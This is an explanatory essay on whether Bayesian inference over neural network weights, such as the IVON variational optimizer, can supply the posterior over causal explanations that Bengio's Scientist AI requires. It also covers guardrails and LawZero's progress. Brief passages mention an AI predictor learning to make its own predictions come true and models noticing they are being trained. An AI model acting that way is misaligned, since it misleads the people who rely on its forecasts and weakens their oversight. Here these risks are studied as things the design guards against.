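# Whether Bayesian methods over network weights are the inference that Scientist AI needs

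## What is a posterior, and why does it matter what it is a posterior over?

Scientist AI is a design for an AI system that explains the world and reports how probable its explanations are, without pursuing goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, leads the work on it. The design relies on Bayesian inference, a statistical method of learning by revising probabilities as data come in. Researchers have applied Bayesian inference to neural networks since the early 1990s, and the resulting field, Bayesian deep learning, now has methods that run on large language models. Those methods are a natural candidate for the inference that Scientist AI needs.

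Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) write in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that most past work in the area tried to represent "the posterior distribution over the weights of a neural network". For Scientist AI, they instead propose "a neural network (not a distribution over neural networks)" that generates a distribution over causal models, which are accounts of what causes what. Both approaches compute something called a posterior, but the first assigns probabilities to network weights and the second to causal models.

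If a posterior over weights can stand in for a posterior over explanations, recent progress on weight posteriors brings Scientist AI closer. Otherwise, that progress may be weak evidence, or none, that anyone can build Scientist AI.

### A fever in a town

Suppose a fever breaks out in a town, and a health officer considers four theories about its source: the well, the food market, both, or neither. Before she reads the case records, she gives each theory a probability based on earlier outbreaks. These are her priors. Then she reads the records and estimates, for each theory, how probable such records would be if that theory were true. These are the likelihoods. They need not add up to 1, because each assumes a different theory is true.

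Bayes' rule tells her to multiply. Prior times likelihood gives each theory an unnormalised weight, and dividing each weight by the total of all four gives the posterior, the probabilities of the theories after she has taken the data into account:

$$p(h \mid D) = \frac{p(h)\,p(D \mid h)}{\sum_{h'} p(h')\,p(D \mid h')}$$

Here $h$ is a theory, or hypothesis, and $D$ is the data.

| Source of the fever | Prior | Likelihood | Unnormalised weight | Posterior |
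|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.40 | 0.025 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Well only | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| Market only | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.10 | 1.0 |

The officer can already see from the unnormalised weights that the well theory is four times as probable as the theory that neither is a source. She needs the total only to turn such ratios into probabilities. In most problems, nobody can compute the total, and some methods, including GFlowNets, learn from the unnormalised weights alone.

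The officer must decide whether to close the market. The most probable single theory is the well, at 0.4, and on that theory the market is harmless. But the market is a source on two of the four theories, and their posteriors add up to 0.5. If she acts only on the most probable theory, she leaves open a market that is as likely as not to be making people ill. If she instead chooses by likelihood alone, as ordinary maximum-likelihood training does, she picks "both", which has the highest likelihood but a posterior of only 0.2, and wrongly treats the market as a certain cause.

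The officer can add up posteriors when every theory gives a yes or no answer, but most theories give a probability, so the officer has to average. Suppose a visitor who eats at the market but never drinks from the well falls ill with probability 0.2 if the market is a source and 0.02 if it is not. Weighting each theory's probability by its posterior gives 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.11, whereas the well theory alone gives 0.02. This weighted average is the posterior predictive, the probability of a new outcome averaged over all the possibilities.

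If the officer's priors and likelihoods match the way outbreaks really arise, about eleven in a hundred such visitors will fall ill over many towns like this one. Her 0.11 is then calibrated, meaning that the stated probability matches the observed frequency. A colleague who always trusts the leading theory says 0.02, which is overconfident because the same eleven in a hundred fall ill. Modern neural networks are often overconfident too, as Wilson and Izmailov (2020) note in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*. Bengio and colleagues give a reason. When several explanations fit the data equally well, the usual training objectives score a learner just as highly for putting all its belief in one of them as for spreading its belief among them.

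For decisions about harm, even the average may not be cautious enough. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, imagine a committee whose members hold different theories, all equally compatible with the evidence. One unknown member is right, and that member may be in the minority. They propose multiplying each theory's posterior by the probability of harm it predicts, then using the prediction of the theory with the largest product. For the visitor, that is the market theory (0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, against 0.04 for "both" and 0.008 for the well), so the cautious estimate is 0.2 instead of the average, 0.11. They prove that, with enough independent observations, this estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm, provided the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero.

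That condition limits everything in the table. If mosquitoes spread the fever, the four posteriors still add up to 1, and the well still comes out on top. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that preferring one theory over its rivals does not confirm that the theory is adequate, so a system should also test its preferred theories directly against the data. The same weakness appears in working software. Large Language Bayes, a method that Domke introduced in 2025, has a language model propose candidate statistical models and weights each by how well it accounts for the data. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) points out that this weighting presumes at least one candidate is adequate.

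### When there are too many theories to add up

The officer can easily add up the weights of four theories, but thirty possible sources, each either a cause or not, make more than a billion combinations, and the total requires the weight of every one. *Variational Inference*, a review for statisticians (Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe, 2016), gives a standard example. Sorting $n$ observations into $K$ groups allows $K^n$ assignments, and the exact total includes all of them. Real problems therefore need approximation.

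Missing a mode is much worse than the other ways an approximate posterior can go wrong. A mode is a region of high probability, separated from other such regions by theories of low probability. Bengio argues in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* that a spurious mode, one that appears only in the approximation, mostly makes a system more careful than it needs to be, while a missing mode makes it confidently wrong. A missing mode is also hard to notice, because a system that draws theories from its own approximation will almost never draw the ones it has missed. If the officer's approximation leaves out every theory involving the market, she will report that the market is safe, and nothing in her own samples will reveal the mistake.

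Variational inference turns the problem into one of optimisation. The statistician picks a family of simple distributions and searches it for the member $q$ closest to the true posterior $p$. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_h q(h)\,\log\frac{q(h)}{p(h)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and grows when $q$ puts probability where $p$ has little. The troublesome total shifts the divergence by the same amount for every candidate $q$, so the search can ignore it. Swapping $q$ and $p$ changes the result. In this order, a theory to which $q$ gives no probability adds nothing to the sum, however probable it is under $p$, so $q$ can drop a whole mode with little increase in the divergence. Blei and colleagues report that variational inference generally underestimates the spread of the posterior.

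The choice of family matters as much as the search. If the officer allows only distributions that put all the probability on one theory, the closest is the one that picks the well, with a divergence of 0.92 (using natural logarithms), and she is again relying on a single explanation. If she instead allows any distribution that treats "the well is a source" and "the market is a source" as independent, the best one has a divergence of only 0.09 and gives the market a probability of just under 0.5, which is almost exactly right. But it gives "both" a probability of 0.31 and "neither" 0.19, while the true posterior gives them 0.20 and 0.10. Given the records, probably only one of the two sources was at work. No distribution in the family can represent this dependence between the sources, so more computing time would not help.

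Even a good approximation may be too slow if the search has to start again for every new question. Amortized inference does most of the computation in advance, by training a network once on many simulated problems so that it can answer new ones quickly. *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* (Zammit-Mangion, Sainsbury-Dale and Huser, 2024) traces the name to accounting, where to amortize is to write off an initial cost gradually. It gives the example of a NASA satellite that takes about a million measurements of light spectra a day, each needing its own Bayesian estimate of carbon dioxide. Once trained for such a task, a network can be several orders of magnitude faster than classical sampling methods. The health officer could likewise simulate thousands of outbreaks under each theory, train a network to infer the theory from the records, and then give it the records of any new town.

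### Two averages

The weights of a neural network are the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs and intermediate results. Training adjusts these weights, and a large language model has billions of them. Suppose the officer trains a network to predict from a resident's habits whether the resident will fall ill. Ordinary training ends with one setting of the weights. Wilson and Izmailov describe this as crude Bayesian inference that puts all the posterior probability on that one setting, much as the officer does when she trusts only the well theory.

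The Bayesian alternative starts with a prior over possible settings of the weights, uses the data to compute a posterior over them, and averages the predictions of all the resulting networks. Exact computation is generally infeasible for modern networks, as *Flowing with Confidence* (2026) notes, so here too the field depends on approximations. With $x$ for the question and $y$ for a possible answer, the posterior predictive $p(y \mid x, D)$ takes one of two forms, depending on what one averages over:

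$$\underbrace{\int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw}_{\text{over weights } w} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\sum_h p(y \mid x, h)\,p(h \mid D)}_{\text{over hypotheses } h}$$

Both formulas multiply what each possibility predicts by how probable that possibility is, then add up the results. One uses an integral only because weights vary continuously, while the theories form a discrete list. The important difference is that a value of $h$ is a claim about the town, such as "the market is a source and the well is not", while a value of $w$ is a long list of numbers used to turn a resident's habits into a probability of illness.

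Both camps use the word "hypothesis", so the word alone doesn't settle what a posterior is over. Wilson and Izmailov recommend averaging over many settings of the weights instead of relying on "one hypothesis", meaning a single setting, and *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) uses the word the same way. As an example of rival explanations, Bengio himself mentions different neural networks that fit the data equally well. This usage is fine, because a network that predicts who falls ill amounts to a guess about how illness depends on habits.

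The problem arises with questions that the network's output does not cover, such as whether closing a market would reduce illness. Suppose the records show that people who visit the market fall ill more often. The food might infect them, or people who already feel feverish might go there to buy remedies. Both explanations can fit the records equally well, and networks that fit the records will make the same predictions about who is likely to be ill whichever is true. But closing the market would help only if the food is infecting people. Bengio points to the general result that even unlimited observational data can be compatible with several causal models. A posterior over causal models keeps both explanations and gives a probability that closing the market would work. A posterior over the weights of this particular network can be justifiably very narrow without providing that probability.

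A posterior over hypotheses also does not require a posterior over weights. *Near-instantaneous Atmospheric Retrievals and Model Comparison with FASTER* (2025) describes a network that takes in atmospheric observations and returns the posterior probabilities of all the competing models within milliseconds. It does this in a single pass through one trained network, and the output represents all the uncertainty about models.

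Scientist AI has stayed on that side of the distinction as its design has developed. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) aims to approximate a highly expressive posterior over four kinds of variables: statements in natural language, mathematics or code, each true or false; causal models that connect the statements; random noise; and a record of which facts reached the dataset. These variables do not include the weights of the network that approximates the posterior.

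## What does Scientist AI need to infer?

The health officer began with four theories, but Scientist AI would begin with a large collection of text and measurements and no list of theories. People could ask it about anything they can put into words. Bengio's group described how this might work in 2025 and again in 2026. The goal in both versions is a posterior over explanations, but the learned parts have different roles, so the two versions need somewhat different kinds of inference.

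### The 2025 design

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues divided Scientist AI into a world model and an inference machine. The world model is a neural network that takes observations and generates theories. Each theory consists of statements in ordinary or formal language and a record of which statements are direct causes of which others. The network should generate theories in proportion to their posterior probability. If the officer had such a network, about four in ten of the theories it generated would point to the well alone.

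The prior favours short theories because a theory's prior probability falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write it down. If each extra bit halves the prior, a theory ten bits longer than its rival must make the data about a thousand times as probable to reach the same posterior probability. The design can therefore allow theories of any length without giving much probability to needlessly complicated ones. However, the number of bits depends on the language used to write the theory, and Bengio and colleagues leave that choice open.

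Scientist AI is meant to use statements that are true or false because a language model assigns probabilities to wordings. A claim can be nearly certain while any particular sentence expressing it is improbable, because it can be worded in many other ways. With true-or-false statements, one can also find the probability of a whole argument by multiplying the probabilities of its steps, each given that the earlier steps are true.

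The inference machine is a second network that takes a question and a possible answer and returns the answer's posterior predictive probability. There are too many possibilities to add up exactly. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, estimating how likely it is to be raining when the grass is wet requires considering snow, sleet, sprinklers and every other cause that the question leaves out. The inference machine would amortize this work by training on examples that the world model generates, as many as the computing budget allows.

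Real data is then needed only to identify the good theories. Bengio and colleagues compare this to the game of Go, whose rules fit on a page of code although nobody can compute perfect play. AlphaGo, the program that surpassed the best human players, could generate unlimited practice games from those rules. The comparison is weak in one respect, because AlphaGo's designers knew the rules of Go, while Scientist AI would have to learn the rules of the world. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that systems like AlphaGo have generally done less well when they had to learn their world model. They also note that, as of 2025, researchers had tried the relevant inference methods only on theories that were in narrow domains and short enough for a fairly small network to generate.

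The two parts also depend on each other. To weigh a theory, the world model needs its likelihood, and computing that exactly means summing over every possibility the theory leaves open. The inference machine would estimate this sum, and would tend to underestimate it when the theory requires a lot of computation. Bengio and colleagues see an advantage in this. Quantum physics covers large molecules in principle, but the calculations soon become impossible, so a system with limited computing power would come to rely on chemistry, as human scientists do. However, the system's posterior would not quite match the one Bayes' rule defines, because theories that require less computation would get extra probability.

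Inference can also miss a mode, or region of high probability, entirely. Bengio and colleagues compare the world model to a visually impaired person trying to find every mountain on Earth with only an altimeter. Height stands for probability, and the searcher learns the height of a place only by going there. Patterns in the terrain help with guessing where other mountains are, but the searcher can't be sure that none remain. As a partial remedy, Bengio and colleagues would give the system every theory that scientists have proposed. This would keep it from overlooking known explanations but wouldn't help it find the ones nobody has thought of yet, which is where a scientific AI would be most useful.

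### Two plans on different timescales

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues propose two plans for building the system, which they want to pursue in parallel because they don't know how soon dangerous AI agents will arrive. In the short term, they would fine-tune an existing frontier model to generate explanatory hypotheses. The result would be a guardrail, a system that estimates how much harm could result if another AI carried out a user's request. In the long term, they would train a new system from scratch to match the full Bayesian posterior. They expect much stronger safety guarantees from this system because it would never have learned to imitate people or to earn rewards.

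LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded in June 2025 to build Scientist AI, chose a similar order. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, it planned to start with open-source models. Once it had demonstrated the method, it hoped to convince donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading systems. Bengio said that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. If he is right, an inference method that works only on small problems would not be enough, even for the less ambitious plan.

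LoRA fine-tunes a large model by training small added matrices. Bayesian versions of it, which estimate a posterior over weights, work on existing language models, so they could be used directly in the short-term plan. They are less closely connected to the long-term plan, which has no pretrained model to fine-tune.

### The 2026 design, step by step

LawZero announced the second version of the design in a press release of 2 July 2026, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*. This version is far more formal. Its main learned part is the Predictor, which takes over most of the inference machine's role.

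The design starts with true-or-false statements, each of which must make a definite claim about the world, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030." "Hello!" makes no such claim, but "Yoshua uttered Hello!" does. A causal model is a computer program that specifies, for any statement, its direct causes and a rule for determining whether the statement is true from those causes and some random noise. Each causal model is also a true-or-false variable, so it can have its own probability.

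The prior $P_0$ gives every causal model some probability. Conditioning it on a dataset $D_n$ of $n$ records gives the posterior $P_n$, which defines the right answer to every query. For a statement $y$ in a context $x$,

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n).$$

The designers must then prepare the dataset through a process that Bengio and colleagues call contextualization, which sorts the records into two kinds. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems go in as facts. Nearly everything else goes in as a communication act, with its source and date. For example, the dataset records only that the Flat Earth Society wrote in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. Whether the Earth does so is a latent variable, which nobody has observed and the system must infer.

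*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), LawZero's non-technical overview, gives the reason for this step. If someone flooded the internet with pages declaring that the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model trained on them would become more likely to repeat the claim, while a system trained on contextualized records would learn more about the people who make it. Likewise, twenty residents of the fever town who blame the well might all be repeating one rumour. Their statements are evidence about the well only to the extent that the well being a source of the fever would explain why they made them.

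The Predictor, $Q$, is a neural network that takes a query $(x, y)$ and returns its estimate of $P_n(y \mid x)$, a number between 0 and 1. It keeps no memory of earlier queries. In LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, an illustrative Predictor gives the Montreal rain statement a probability of 0.05. A language model also computes probabilities, but for which words come next.

The Explainer is a second learned part. For a given query, it proposes a small set of latent statements that might help to explain the matter. It doesn't decide whether they are true. The Predictor supplies a probability for each, and the system samples truth values from those probabilities. The Predictor can therefore answer directly, in one pass through the network, or by averaging over $K$ samples $z_1, \dots, z_K$:

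$$Q_{\text{averaged}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} Q_{\text{direct}}(y \mid x, z_k), \qquad z_k \sim Q_{\text{direct}}(\,\cdot \mid x)$$

For the visitor who eats at the market, the Explainer might propose the statement "the market is a source of the fever". If the Predictor assigns the same probabilities as the officer did, the average over many samples settles at her posterior predictive, 0.11. If the Predictor's direct answer is instead 0.03, its probabilities contradict each other, and the training objective should penalise such inconsistencies. The person who asked can also read the proposed statement to see what the answer depends on.

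If the Predictor matched the posterior exactly, its answer would not depend on which statements the Explainer proposed. Averaging over whether the visitor owns a hat would also give 0.11. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat the Explainer as a way to save computation and not as a source of truth. In 2025, the world model had to generate theories in proportion to their posterior probability. Now the Explainer, by definition, only has to propose relevant statements, and the Predictor must get the probabilities right.

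The change doesn't remove the danger of a missing mode. The Predictor learns about unobserved facts mainly through the statements that the Explainer proposes during training. If the Explainer never proposes that the market is a source, the Predictor may get little training in assessing that possibility. As a safeguard, whenever a record reports that someone made a claim, the Explainer must also propose the claim itself as a statement to be judged true or false. One recorded resident blaming the market is therefore enough for the market theory to be included, but the safeguard doesn't cover theories that nobody has voiced.

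### An objective without an algorithm

To train the Predictor, the designers need an objective $J$, a number that measures how far $Q$ is from the posterior. Bengio and colleagues require that

$$J(P_n) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad J(Q) > 0 \ \text{ for every } Q \neq P_n.$$

The posterior is then the only minimiser, and any sequence of Predictors whose loss approaches zero must approach the posterior on every query.

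The difficulty in meeting this requirement is finding an objective that is minimised only when $Q(y \mid x)$ equals $P_n(y \mid x)$ for every query, and that a computer can evaluate without already knowing the posterior. A weighted sum of the squared differences between the two over all queries, with every weight positive, has the right minimiser because it is zero only when they agree everywhere. But it is useless in practice, since computing it requires the posterior.

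GFlowNets are one candidate, since they can learn from unnormalised probabilities alone. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues said the inference machine could build on them, and also mentioned related diffusion methods. The 2026 paper doesn't commit to GFlowNets or any other training algorithm. A footnote cites, as an early implementation, a GFlowNet that infers causal structure, and elsewhere Bengio and colleagues describe training as removing inconsistencies among the Predictor's beliefs. A method that started with a posterior over network weights would also be acceptable if it produced the right probabilities for statements.

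Scientist AI's design forbids any training signal that depends on what happens, or on what someone expects or wants to happen, after the system releases an answer. A Predictor that learned from the effects of its answers might learn to make them come true. LawZero gives the example of a footballer in Brazil's World Cup team who wants to predict the result accurately. He can predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly on purpose. The rule also covers the choice between saved versions of the network. The dataset stays fixed during a training run, and later observations can enter only a new dataset for a new run.

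The Predictor must still forecast the effects of its answers, because the guardrail depends on these forecasts. Suppose a user asks whether a procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor's answer is 55%. Before releasing that number, a separate program queries the Predictor for the probability of serious harm if the user sees it and the probability if the user gets no answer. In LawZero's example, the first probability is 30%, which is far too high, so the program withholds the answer. Both queries are about interventions, so the system needs causal knowledge to answer them.

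### What the design takes for granted

The case for accuracy depends on an assumption about convergence. Let $Q_t$ be the Predictor after $t$ steps of training, and let $\lambda_n$ describe how often different queries come up in use. Bengio and colleagues assume that there is a margin of error $\delta_t$, shrinking to zero, such that

$$\lambda_n\big(\{(x,y) : |Q_t(y \mid x) - P_n(y \mid x)| > \delta_t\}\big) \to 0.$$

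In words, the share of queries on which the Predictor is noticeably wrong becomes as small as one likes with enough training.

From this they prove that confident mistakes become rare. Suppose the Predictor puts the probability of some harm below 0.05 when the posterior puts it above 0.1. The two differ by more than 0.05, so once $\delta_t$ falls below 0.05, the assumption makes such cases vanishingly rare. The proof is sound, but it depends almost entirely on the assumption. The dispute is over whether a trainable network can approach the posterior over explanations, and the uniqueness of the minimiser does not settle it, because training may stop well short of the minimum. The assumption also sets no rate of convergence and allows large errors on queries that seldom come up. Bengio and colleagues leave it to future work to measure how much error remains after a given amount of computation.

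They also require a realizable model class, meaning that at least one causal model available to the system is correct. The officer's list didn't meet this requirement because it left out mosquitoes. Scientist AI's list contains every theory that someone could write as a program of any length, so it always includes the mosquito theory, with a prior above zero. This makes the requirement mathematically plausible, but in practice the system can examine only a tiny part of the list, so it still has the problem of finding the correct theory.

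No completed algorithm for contextualization exists yet. Bengio and colleagues specify what its output must look like but leave the method open. They also assume that the Predictor will learn what a plain factual statement means in fields where almost all its records report what people said. They argue that one fact can explain many separate reports, paraphrases and measurements, so treating it as a fact is the simplest way to account for them all. They say this assumption needs testing, for example by checking whether the Predictor's answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation.

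The paper's main safety theorem does not fill these gaps. It concerns dangerous Predictors, meaning those whose errors would let serious harm past the guardrail. The probability that training produces one is at most the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before training, among those with a similar loss, multiplied by the largest factor by which training can increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small because the harms they have in mind need many coordinated errors. For example, they imagine a mental-health chatbot that could hurt 100 users only if the guardrail failed on 100 separate turns with each. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error and the errors were independent, the share of dangerous Predictors would be $10^{-20000}$. They offer this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

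The safety theorem does not cover honest mistakes that come from too little data or computation. The officer who overlooks the market theory and declares the market safe has made this kind of mistake. The system would need good inference to avoid such mistakes.

### What LawZero has built so far

The long-term plan is to train the Predictor without starting from a pretrained language model, which has already learned to imitate people. Fornasiere and colleagues want to initialise it at random, because a random network is very unlikely to have coherent goals. But Bengio and colleagues allow that experiments on a pretrained model could provide evidence that the approach is safer and reasons more accurately, provided that researchers fine-tune the model with the Scientist AI objective and on contextualized data. Bayesian fine-tuning on ordinary text meets neither condition, so it can support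 the design only indirectly.

In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues described the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scales. By late November, LawZero's *Research* page listed one experiment. The researchers disturbed the internal activations of language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models processed a particular sentence, then asked the models which sentence it was. The models could often identify it with perfect accuracy. The experiment bears on whether a model might notice that it is in training, but it doesn't test a Predictor, an Explainer or any approximation to a posterior.

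In September 2026, LawZero announced C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, as BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reported. It plans to spend some of this on computing infrastructure, so money is no longer the obvious obstacle. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November, gives 2027 as the date for the first working products, beginning with a guardrail. But the 2026 paper still lists efficient approximation of the posterior, with calibrated uncertainty, as an open problem, so for now evidence that the inference is feasible has to come mostly from other systems.

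### Six requirements for the inference

Together, the two versions of the design set six requirements for any proposed method, including one that works with weights.

1. The hypotheses must be statements that people can read, and they must include latent ones, such as "the market is a source of the fever". A setting of a network's weights does not qualify unless someone can translate it into such statements.
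2. The method must cover rival explanations. It has to keep every explanation with substantial posterior probability, including those that are hard to reach from the ones it has already found.
3. It must answer arbitrary conditional queries, giving the probability of one statement in the context of others. Some of these queries concern interventions, such as closing the market, and retraining for each new question would be too slow.
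4. Its target must separate truth from assertion. The probability that the well is a source is a different quantity from the probability that a resident will say so.
5. Its error must fall as computation increases, with the data held fixed. The officer's approximation that treated the well and the market as independent fails here.
6. Its training must use no signal from the effects of deployed answers, even when engineers are only choosing which version of a trained network to release.

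## How does a variational optimizer learn a distribution over a network's weights?

A variational optimizer trains a neural network much like an ordinary optimizer, but it learns a distribution over the weights instead of a single set of weights. The distribution contains no readable hypotheses, so on its own it fails the first of the six requirements. The method is still relevant to Scientist AI because it performs approximate Bayesian inference on networks with up to billions of weights. On small networks, researchers have also compared the approximation with something close to the exact posterior.

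### The objective

Ordinary training looks for the weights $w$ with the lowest average loss $\bar\ell(w)$ over $N$ training examples. For a classifier or a language model, the loss on an example is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer, so a low loss means a high likelihood. Variational training looks instead for the distribution $q(w)$ that minimises

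$$\mathcal{L}(q) = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{q(w)}\big[\bar\ell(w)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big),$$

where $p(w)$ is the prior and $\lambda$ is normally $N$. The loss term is the average loss of networks drawn from $q$. On its own, it would shrink $q$ to a single point, the network that fits best. The divergence term measures how far $q$ has moved from the prior. It grows without limit as $q$ shrinks to a point, so some spread always remains. More data gives the loss term more influence, and the spread narrows.

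Minimising this objective with $\lambda = N$ is the same as finding the $q$ closest to the weight posterior, because

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w \mid D)\big) = N\,\mathbb{E}_{q(w)}\big[\bar\ell(w)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big) + \log p(D).$$

The last term is the logarithm of the total from Bayes' rule, which the search can again ignore.

The simple family is usually the diagonal Gaussian, which gives each weight an independent bell curve with a mean $m$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. This doubles the number of values to learn. A full Gaussian would also record how each pair of weights varies together, which would take almost eight quadrillion more numbers for a network of 125 million weights.

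### Why early versions fell behind

Alex Graves (2011) and Charles Blundell and colleagues (2015) minimised the objective directly, by gradient descent on the means and standard deviations. Their early results were promising, but the methods did not scale to larger networks. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) lists the causes that researchers suspected, including noisy gradients and poor priors, and cites several theoretical papers that gave reasons to doubt the approach could ever work. According to *Information Geometry of Variational Bayes* (2025), the disappointing results led people to believe that the variational objective itself was inferior to the usual one.

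The trouble came largely from how the optimizers measured the size of a step. Ordinary gradient descent treats a shift of 0.01 in a mean as equally large for every weight. But that shift hardly changes a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, while it moves one with a standard deviation of 0.001 so far that the new curve barely overlaps the old one. Natural-gradient methods measure a step by how much it changes the distribution. For Gaussians, the resulting update is much like that of Adam, the standard optimizer for language models, which scales each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients.

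In 2019 Kazuki Osawa and colleagues used a natural-gradient method to train classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. This took about twice as long as ordinary training because the method had to square each example's gradient separately, whereas standard software computes only the average gradient over a batch.

### One step of IVON

IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton), which Shen and colleagues introduced, removes most of that extra cost. For each weight it keeps a mean $m$, a running average $g$ of the gradient, and a running estimate $h$ of the curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weight moves. Where the curvature is high, even a small error in the weight does damage. Each training step goes as follows:

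1. Draw a value for every weight, $w = m + \sigma z$, where $z$ is random noise from a standard bell curve.
2. Run a batch of examples through the network with these weights and compute the gradient $\hat g$ in the usual way.
3. Estimate the curvature from that gradient and the noise: $\hat h = \hat g\,(w - m)/\sigma^2$.
4. Blend $\hat g$ and $\hat h$ into the running averages $g$ and $h$.
5. Move the mean: $m \leftarrow m - \alpha\,(g + \delta m)/(h + \delta)$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\delta$ represents the pull of the prior.
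6. Reset the spread: $\sigma = 1/\sqrt{\lambda (h + \delta)}$.

An example with a single weight shows why the curvature estimate works. Suppose the loss is $2(w - 1.5)^2$, which has its minimum at 1.5 and a curvature of 4 everywhere, and the weight's distribution has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1. If the noise puts the weight at 2.1, the gradient is 2.4 and the curvature estimate is 2.4 × 0.1 / 0.01 = 24. If it puts the weight at 1.9, the gradient is 1.6 and the estimate is −16. The two estimates average to 4, the true curvature, and IVON computes them using only the gradients it already needs for training and the noise it adds to the weight.

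The average gradient is 2, and dividing it by the curvature gives 0.5, so (ignoring $\delta$) a full step takes the mean from 2 to 1.5, which is the minimum. This is Newton's method, which gives the optimizer part of its name. With $\lambda = 25$, the new standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{25 \times 4} = 0.1$. A weight with four times the curvature would get half the standard deviation, because the data determine it more precisely.

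The example also shows how noisy the estimates are, at 24 and −16 for a true value of 4. IVON therefore averages over a very long stretch of training. In the GPT-2 runs below, each new estimate counted for only one part in 100,000. A run of negative estimates could still push $h$ below zero, where the formula for the spread breaks down, so the update has an extra term:

$$h \leftarrow \beta_2 h + (1-\beta_2)\,\hat h + \frac{(1-\beta_2)^2\,(h - \hat h)^2}{2\,(h+\delta)}.$$

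Here $\beta_2$ is the share of the old average kept at each step. With the extra term, $h + \delta$ cannot fall by more than half in one step, so it stays positive.

Adam also computes one gradient per step and stores two running averages for each weight. IVON's extra work is to draw the noise and do a few multiplications. Shen and colleagues found that a small image classifier took the same time with either optimizer, but GPT-2 models took 19% to 23% longer with IVON and needed somewhat more memory. They suggest that the noise sampling and unoptimised code may explain the difference. *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (2025) reports a smaller overhead of 0.8% to 4.2% on models that answer questions about images.

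Using the distribution can take more compute than learning it. Predicting with only the mean weights takes one pass, as in an ordinary network. Shen and colleagues average the predictions of 64 sampled networks in most of their uncertainty tests, which takes 64 passes.

### Language models and image classifiers from scratch

Shen and colleagues compared IVON with AdamW, a common version of Adam, by training three language models of OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 design on about 49 billion tokens of web text. They measured perplexity on held-out text. A perplexity of 13 means that the model's predictions of the next token are, on average, as uncertain as a random pick from 13 equally likely tokens.

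| GPT-2 model | Perplexity with AdamW | Perplexity with IVON |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters | 18.1 | 17.9 |
| 355 million parameters | 14.5 | 14.1 |
| 773 million parameters | 13.0 | 12.6 |

The gains are small, and tuning may account for part of them, since the team took AdamW's settings from earlier work but searched for IVON's on a smaller model. Even so, the result showed that variational training can work on language models, which had long been in doubt. Averaging the predictions of more than eight sampled networks lowered the perplexity further.

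The largest image classifier tested for calibration was a ResNet-50, a network with 25.6 million parameters, trained on ImageNet. Training it with IVON instead of AdamW reduced expected calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, from 0.066 to 0.022 and raised accuracy from 75.2% to 77.5%.

Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is a stronger baseline because it often does better than AdamW on images. It reached 76.6% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.038. IVON's calibration error was only slightly lower, at 0.035, when it used just its mean weights. Averaging 64 sampled networks lowered it to 0.022. On this task, at least, the spread that IVON learned improved calibration beyond what its mean weights achieved alone.

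A later comparison supports the more modest claim that variational training can match ordinary training from scratch but doesn't reliably beat it. In *SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction*, Daheim, Möllenhoff and colleagues (2025) trained the 125-million-parameter GPT-2 again and found a perplexity of 18.0 with IVON and 18.4 with AdamW. On ImageNet, however, IVON, SGD and AdamW performed about equally well.

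Daheim and colleagues also tried to make IVON learn faster by periodically correcting its updates with information from a much larger batch. Perplexity fell to 17.4, but the corrections required many extra gradients, and ordinary IVON with triple the batch size gave similar results with the same amount of computation.

### Where scale stands in late 2026

The 773-million-parameter GPT-2 from 2024 still appears to be the largest language model trained from scratch with a variational optimizer. Larger runs have started from pretrained networks. *Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports a diagonal Gaussian over the 305 million weights of an image model. It centres the prior on publicly available pretrained weights, on the grounds that training such a network from scratch is very difficult. The resulting distribution describes weights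 near one known solution and gives little information about solutions elsewhere.

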